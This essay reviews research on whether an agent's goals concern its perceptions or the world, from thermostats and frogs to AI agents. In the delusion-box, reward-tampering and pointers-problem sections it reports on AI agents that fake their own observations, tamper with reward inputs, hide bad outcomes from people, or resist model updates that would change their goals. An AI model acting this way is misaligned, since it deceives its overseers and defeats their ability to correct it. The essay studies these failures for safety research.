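Powers proposed a test for finding out which quantity an agent controls. The experimenter disturbs a quantity and compares the change with the one that physics predicts if the agent does nothing. In one example, a sideways force should lift a soldier's arm by about 30 degrees, but it moves only 1 degree, so the soldier must be controlling the arm's position. For the thermostat, the test gives these changes in degrees:

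| Disturbance | Reading, heating fixed | Reading, thermostat working | Room, heating fixed | Room, thermostat working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An open window cools the room by 5 | −5 | −0.05 | −5 | −0.05 |
| The lamp warms the sensor by 5 | +5 | +0.05 | 0 | −4.95 |

A thermostat controls its sensor's reading rather than the room's temperature. Opening a window on a cold day lowers both, and the thermostat resists both changes, so this case doesn't show which one it controls. If a lamp warms the sensor, however, the thermostat lets the room cool until the reading returns to the set point. Powers accepts that controlling a reading normally also controls something outside the agent, but only while the sensor's properties stay the same.

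The best argument that an agent's goals concern its perceptions starts from the fact that agents achieve steady results by varying their actions. A driver cannot keep a car on the road by holding the steering wheel in one position, because wind, bumps and slopes keep pushing the car off course. The driver would have to predict all of these disturbances to calculate the right movements in advance, but only needs to see where the car is to correct any error, whatever caused it. The driver can base these corrections only on what they perceive.

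Perceptions can also be more complicated than a temperature. When the soldier points at a moving helicopter, one control loop keeps the arm in line with the helicopter by changing the reference signal of another loop, which holds the arm in position. In Powers's theory, these loops form a hierarchy in which each level sets the goals of the level below. A person in the cold room can likewise control how warm they feel by turning the thermostat up to 25. The thermostat still controls its own reading, but the new setting brings the room to 20.

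A better thermostat could detect whether the lamp is on and, if so, subtract 5 degrees from the reading. It would keep its estimate of the room's temperature at 20, and the room would stay at 20 too. We could call this estimate a perception, since the thermostat computes it from its sensors, but we would still have to ask whether the thermostat's goal is to keep the estimate or the room at 20. The answer matters if the thermostat can change the estimate without changing the room's temperature.

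### Signals from the goal

An earlier account of purpose put the goal outside the agent. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed toward a final condition in which the agent reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in this sense, but a clock is not, because its movement has no final condition.

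Rosenblueth and colleagues argue that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which the agent uses signals from the goal to correct its errors. For example, a torpedo that homes in on a ship's light can turn back toward the light whenever it drifts away. If it corrects too strongly, it may overshoot by more each time and miss. They compare this to patients with damage to the brain's cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their mouths.

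Some purposeful actions are too fast for such corrections. When a frog strikes at a fly, signals from its eyes probably cannot reach its muscles in time to change the movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues still count the strike as purposeful because the frog saw the fly beforehand. They therefore require signals from the goal at some point, but not throughout the action.

This requirement fails if the object of the goal does not exist. A person can spend all night looking for a ghost, and the search is plainly purposeful, but no ghost sends any signals. We also cannot describe the person's goal as a relation to an existing object. If the torpedo is fired into an empty sea, it searches just as it would with a ship nearby, yet on this account it has no goal to receive signals from.

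Both later views avoid the problem by putting a description of the goal inside the agent. For Powers, this description is the reference signal, which can specify a perception the agent will never have. On the other view, the person's model contains a variable for ghosts, and the person wants that variable to have a certain value. This model explains what the person is doing even though it is wrong.

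### What the frog is trying to catch

The frog also raises a problem for anyone who wants to read a goal off an agent's behaviour. It snaps at any small, dark, moving thing, including a pellet from an air gun. Philosophers disagree about what the state in its brain that triggers the snap represents, and so about what the frog is trying to catch. There are three main candidates:

| What the frog catches | If the goal is flies | If the goal is food | If the goal is small, dark, moving things |
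|---|---|---|---|
| a fly | success | success | success |
| another edible insect | mistake | success | success |
| a pellet | mistake | mistake | success |

The frog snaps the same way in every row, so its snapping does not show which column is right. Its normal surroundings don't help much either, because most small, dark, moving things there are edible insects.

One approach is to ask why the frog has this ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, on teleological theories, what a state represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. These functions are usually what natural selection favoured the systems for. But natural selection favoured frogs that snapped at small, dark, moving things because those things were food. Both "small, dark, moving thing" and "food" are part of the explanation, so the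 theory needs a further rule to choose between them.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan argues that a signal's meaning depends on the system that uses it. *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with monkeys that run into trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. The first call means "leopard" and the second "eagle" because each response helps the monkeys survive when that predator is present. By the same rule, the frog's signal means "food", since snapping helps the frog only if it catches something it can eat.

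*How Frogs See the World* objects that this answer does not fit the best scientific explanations of what frogs do. To explain why a frog snaps at a pellet, we need to say that the pellet is small, dark and moving, which the word "food" leaves out. This objection is good if we want to predict the next snap, but weaker if we want to know when the frog has made a mistake, because a frog that only wanted small, dark, moving things would not be mistaken in swallowing pellets, even if it starved. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* traces the problem to Jerry Fodor's work in 1990 and lists many attempts to solve it, but considers none of them satisfactory.

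Powers's test could narrow the options. In one of his examples, a rat presses a lever that sends a current to a food dispenser. If an experimenter cuts off the current and supplies the food another way, the rat does nothing to restore the current, so it is not controlling the current. Similarly, if a frog stopped snapping when we fed it through a tube, that would suggest it snaps to keep itself fed. But if an indigestible filler also stopped it, the frog would be controlling a feeling of fullness, which is again a perception. This experiment could rule out flies as the goal, but only by replacing them with another quantity the frog can sense.

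### Goals about things nobody senses

John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that people have goals about the world and not only about their perceptions. People value the happiness of others they will never meet. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out whether it is true. Such people want others to be happy, not just to believe that they are, and would not accept a convincing lie as a substitute.

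The essay models a person as an agent that maximizes expected utility, where utility is a function of latent variables. These variables represent things like trees, cars and happy people, which the person infers from the raw data of their eyes and ears. The person cares about these things, not about the data. A person can also value things they have never thought about. To choose between two actions, they only need to know how each would change the variables it affects, so they can ignore everyone whose life will be the same either way.

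This makes it difficult for anyone, including the designers of an AI system, to help such a person. Suppose the system shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks which world they prefer. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote country but appears in hardly any of the pictures. The person may rank that world highly because they don't know about the genocide. They will rank a world lower if mass graves are in the news, so the system may learn to prefer worlds where genocides stay out of the news. It would then satisfy the person's estimate of their own utility at the expense of the utility itself.

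To do better, the system needs to know what in the real world the person's latent variables refer to. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. There should be an answer for trees, because they form a repeating pattern that helps anyone predict the world, and even an alien with a very different model could notice it. There is probably no answer for ghosts. If the system uses the person's model, it inherits their mistakes, but if it uses its own, the things the person values may not appear in it.

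*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes a design for agents with goals of this kind. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then computes its utility from the variables in that model. Hibbard gives the example of wanting one's dogs to be happy. The dogs are out of sight and silent, so Hibbard infers that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. This judgement depends on the model, although past observations helped to build it.

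The designer has to write the goal before the agent has learned its model, so the goal must be a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", for the agent to match to the model later. The description may match nothing in the model, or more than one thing. Hibbard argues that this problem should be manageable in the physical world, where designers know roughly what there is to find, but accepts that the approach will not work in every environment. The model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

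### When the model changes

An agent's goal may stop making sense when the agent improves its model of the world. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology here is the set of things that exist according to a model. For example, a designer might tell an agent to maintain a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it has no obvious way to tell which states meet its goal.

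A goal stated in terms of sensor readings still applies when the agent's model changes, because the possible readings stay the same. The same is true of goals that Kosoy defines by observable consequences. But de Blanc considers a reward signal a poor substitute for a goal, because designers want the agent to change the world and the signal is only a proxy for that. The alternative is to state the goal in terms of the agent's model and translate it when the model changes.

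In De Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells, and has to decide which cell now counts as the goal.

The method looks for two translations, one from the new model's states to the old model's and one back. Each can be probabilistic. With good translations, each model can stand in for the other. To predict the result of a move in the five-cell model, the agent could translate its state into the four-cell model, make the move there and translate the result back. The method uses KL divergence to measure how far such predictions, in both directions, differ from each model's own predictions about moves and readings, and it looks for the translations with the smallest total.

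The best result from ten runs of the search gave these translations from the new cells to the old ones, with probabilities rounded:

| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, each with probability 0.5 | 3 | 4 |

Each new cell's value is the average value of the old cells it translates to. The old goal was cell 4, so new cell 5 gets a value of 1 and the others get 0. The agent goes to the right end, as we would expect.

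The answer is less clear if the original goal was cell 3. The same translation gives new cell 4 a value of 1 and new cell 3 a value of about 0.5, so the agent goes to the cell next to the right end. But old cell 3 was also the third cell from the left, and a designer who had that in mind would want the agent to go to new cell 3. Both descriptions fit the same cell in the four-cell model, so no translation based only on the structure of the models can recover which one the designer meant.

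The method can also leave several translations tied. If the agent has no sensor and the cells form a ring, rotating all the labels changes no prediction, so every cell is an equally good candidate for the goal. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states and would take too much computation for large ones. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

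### The delusion box

Agents that can alter their own sensors provide a sharper test of the two views. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box" between an agent and its environment. As part of each action, the agent can give the box a program that changes the next observation before the agent receives it. They consider four ideal agents, each of which predicts the results of its actions as well as possible but has a different aim:

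| What the agent maximizes | Does it use the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The reward in its observations | yes | it can set every reward to the maximum |
| The chance of soon reaching a goal defined by observations | yes | it can produce the required observations itself |
| Correct predictions of its next observation | yes | it can make every observation predictable |
| Knowledge of its environment | not consistently | it learns nothing from observations that it wrote itself |

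The argument for the first agent depends on how sure it is that the box exists. Let P be that probability, and let r be the average reward the agent could earn honestly if the box does exist. The maximum reward is 1 per step. If the agent tries to use the box, it can expect at least P. If it doesn't, it can expect at most Pr + (1 − P), even if we assume that it would earn the maximum in every world without a box. It therefore uses the box at the latest when

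P > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that could earn 0.5 honestly will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure the box exists, and it can become surer by exploring.

The second agent needs much less confidence, because its reward for reaching the goal halves with every step of delay. Suppose reaching the goal honestly would take eight steps, but displaying the required observations would take only three. Using the box is then worth at least P/2³, compared with 1/2⁸ for reaching the goal honestly, so the agent uses the box if P is above 1/32, or about 3%.

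Ring and Orseau present these as arguments, not complete proofs. They also point out that the first agent can change its reward and leave the rest of its observations alone, so it can still see the world. It may need to do so, because if the environment can damage its program, it has to avoid damage to keep its maximum reward. In a simplified case, they argue, its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is survival. The second and third agents generally have to replace their observations of the world with ones they generate themselves, so they can't see any danger.

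The fourth agent shows that an agent with a goal about its observations does not always deceive itself. It aims to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, and it judges this entirely from its history. It avoids constant use of the box because genuine observations rule out more hypotheses than ones it invents.

### Betting on a hidden fact

Hibbard argues that model-based utility also keeps an agent from using the box. In one example, a variable in the environment is set at random to true or false every four steps. At each step the agent bets on the variable's next value. Its sensor shows the variable, but the agent can make the sensor show any value.

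If the agent leaves the sensor alone, it knows the next value on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it is right (3 + 0.5)/4 = 87.5% of the time. Its average success then depends on what the bet is about:

| The bet has to match | Sensor left alone | Sensor always overridden |
|---|---|---|
| the reading | 0.875 | 1 |
| the variable itself | 0.875 | 0.5 |

An agent that bets on a sensor's reading can override the sensor to make the reading match its bet. An agent that bets on the variable being measured leaves the sensor alone, because according to its model the override would not affect the variable, and the agent would lose information it needs for its next bet.

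Hibbard's other example concerns a variable that the sensors never show. It follows a pattern that the agent can work out from two other variables, except that each step has a 1% chance of disrupting the pattern. With its sensors working, the agent can predict the variable perfectly one step ahead. If it overrode the sensors, it would miss the disruptions as they built up, and its predictions would be right only about 72% of the time after 70 steps and hardly better than chance after 350.

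In both examples, the agent protects its sensors because it needs information. Hibbard notes that this reason disappears if the environment is completely predictable, since the agent can learn the pattern once and never look again. The agent would then neither gain nor lose by deluding itself. Similarly, the robot that can reach cell 1 without a sensor, by moving left nine times, would have no reason to keep its lens clean if it had a camera.

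### Protecting the inputs to a reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies the same problem in agents whose reward comes from a separate program with its own inputs. An agent tampers with these inputs if it changes how they relate to the task more than the designer intended. For example, it may usually turn a camera but not hold a picture in front of it. In another example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its satellite receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

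In their main example, a robot earns rewards for the diamonds its camera shows in a goal area. It can see only four squares of the floor at a time. It can stick a small picture of a diamond to part of its lens by visiting a certain square. It gets the highest reward by covering its whole view with pictures of diamonds and then going to the goal area, where its camera shows four diamonds.

To analyse such cases, Everitt and colleagues draw diagrams with arrows from each cause to its effects. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable for the sake of reward only if a chain of arrows leads from its actions through that variable to its reward. Even then, whether it has one depends on the probabilities and rewards involved. For an ordinary agent of this kind, such a chain runs through the camera.

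Their first remedy is to base the reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. The program can then withhold the reward if the agent has ever done anything suspicious. In the diamond example, it could reward the robot only for taking one step up, one step to the right and then stopping. Such a reward exists for any task that a fixed, deterministic policy can reliably carry out. But a designer who already knew that policy could program the robot to follow it directly.

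The second remedy takes up Hibbard's idea and bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the state. Suppose the better thermostat, which knows what the lamp does, considers switching the lamp on. It predicts a reading of 20, but it also predicts that it would believe the room to be at 15, so it expects no reward for this. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent with a belief-based reward has no reason to influence the model behind its beliefs if three conditions hold:

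- The program that computes the reward does not change.
- The model is private, so that neither it nor the agent's beliefs directly affect the rest of the environment.
- The agent plans as if it will go on using its present model.

An agent that expects its model to change may try to prevent the change if it would alter the agent's goal. For example, the present model might record 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), while an updated model would record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The reward program would then interpret that belief as 90% confidence in state 2, and the agent would start to pursue the opposite goal. This is a small-scale ontological crisis, in which the goal loses its meaning even though the world has not changed.

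Even if all three conditions hold, the reward program must still interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether it is making progress. If no possible observation distinguishes real diamonds from pictures, the agent's beliefs will not distinguish them either. The results also cover only the agent's reasons for tampering, so they do not rule out accidental damage to a sensor.

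These designs don't protect against a reward program that receives only genuine inputs but rewards the wrong thing. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. It occurred in Wang's arithmetic experiment, where training on a flawed scorer made the AI system less accurate without the system having to interfere with the scorer.

### When nothing disturbs the sensors

If nobody ever puts a lamp near the thermostat, its reading always matches the room's temperature. An observer could then record the temperature, the weather and the heating for years without learning whether the thermostat controls its reading or the room's temperature, because every disturbance, like an open window, would change both equally.

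More intelligent agents can be just as hard to classify. Let u be the value of the true state, and let E[u | h] be the agent's estimate of that value after a history h. If the agent updates correctly and takes its own actions into account, then for any policy

E[ E[u | h] ] = E[u].

The value an agent now expects the world to have equals the average of the estimates it expects to make later. An agent that wants its future estimates to be high will therefore make the same choices as one that wants the world to be good. Even a delusion box would not make their choices differ, because an agent that remembers using the box will not believe what it displays. The two goals lead to different choices only if the agent can damage its own memory or reasoning, or if it fails to allow for a change in its sensors.

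An observer can still learn about an agent's goal from whether it interferes with its own sensor when it has the chance. Suppose a thermostat has to pay for fuel but not for switching on a lamp that warms its sensor. If it wants only a reading of 20, it should use the lamp, because it then needs less heat to keep the reading there. If it wants a warm room and knows what the lamp does, it should leave the lamp off, and the observer learns about its goal even though nothing has disturbed the sensor. An offer to check the sensor for a constant error would work similarly. Only an agent that cares about the room has a reason to pay for the check, since the error doesn't affect how well it can hold the reading at 20.

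People also try to affect events they will never observe. They write wills, and Kosoy's donor gives money to save a stranger. A defender of the perceptual view can reply that these people are controlling a present perception, such as the thought that their children will be safe. But parents would not accept a drug that produced the same thought and left their children with nothing. The defender could say that knowing about the drug would spoil the perception, but then "controlling a perception" means little more than acting on one's beliefs about the world, which the other view also accepts.

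Some goals have no effect on behaviour. Wentworth points out that if none of a person's choices can affect a stranger's happiness, we cannot tell from those choices how much the person values it. An observer would have to ask the person or examine how they make decisions. For the simple thermostat, examining the mechanism is enough. The thermostat contains a reading and a setting but nothing that represents the room separately from the reading, so we have no reason to think it has a goal about the room, even if the lamp is never switched on.
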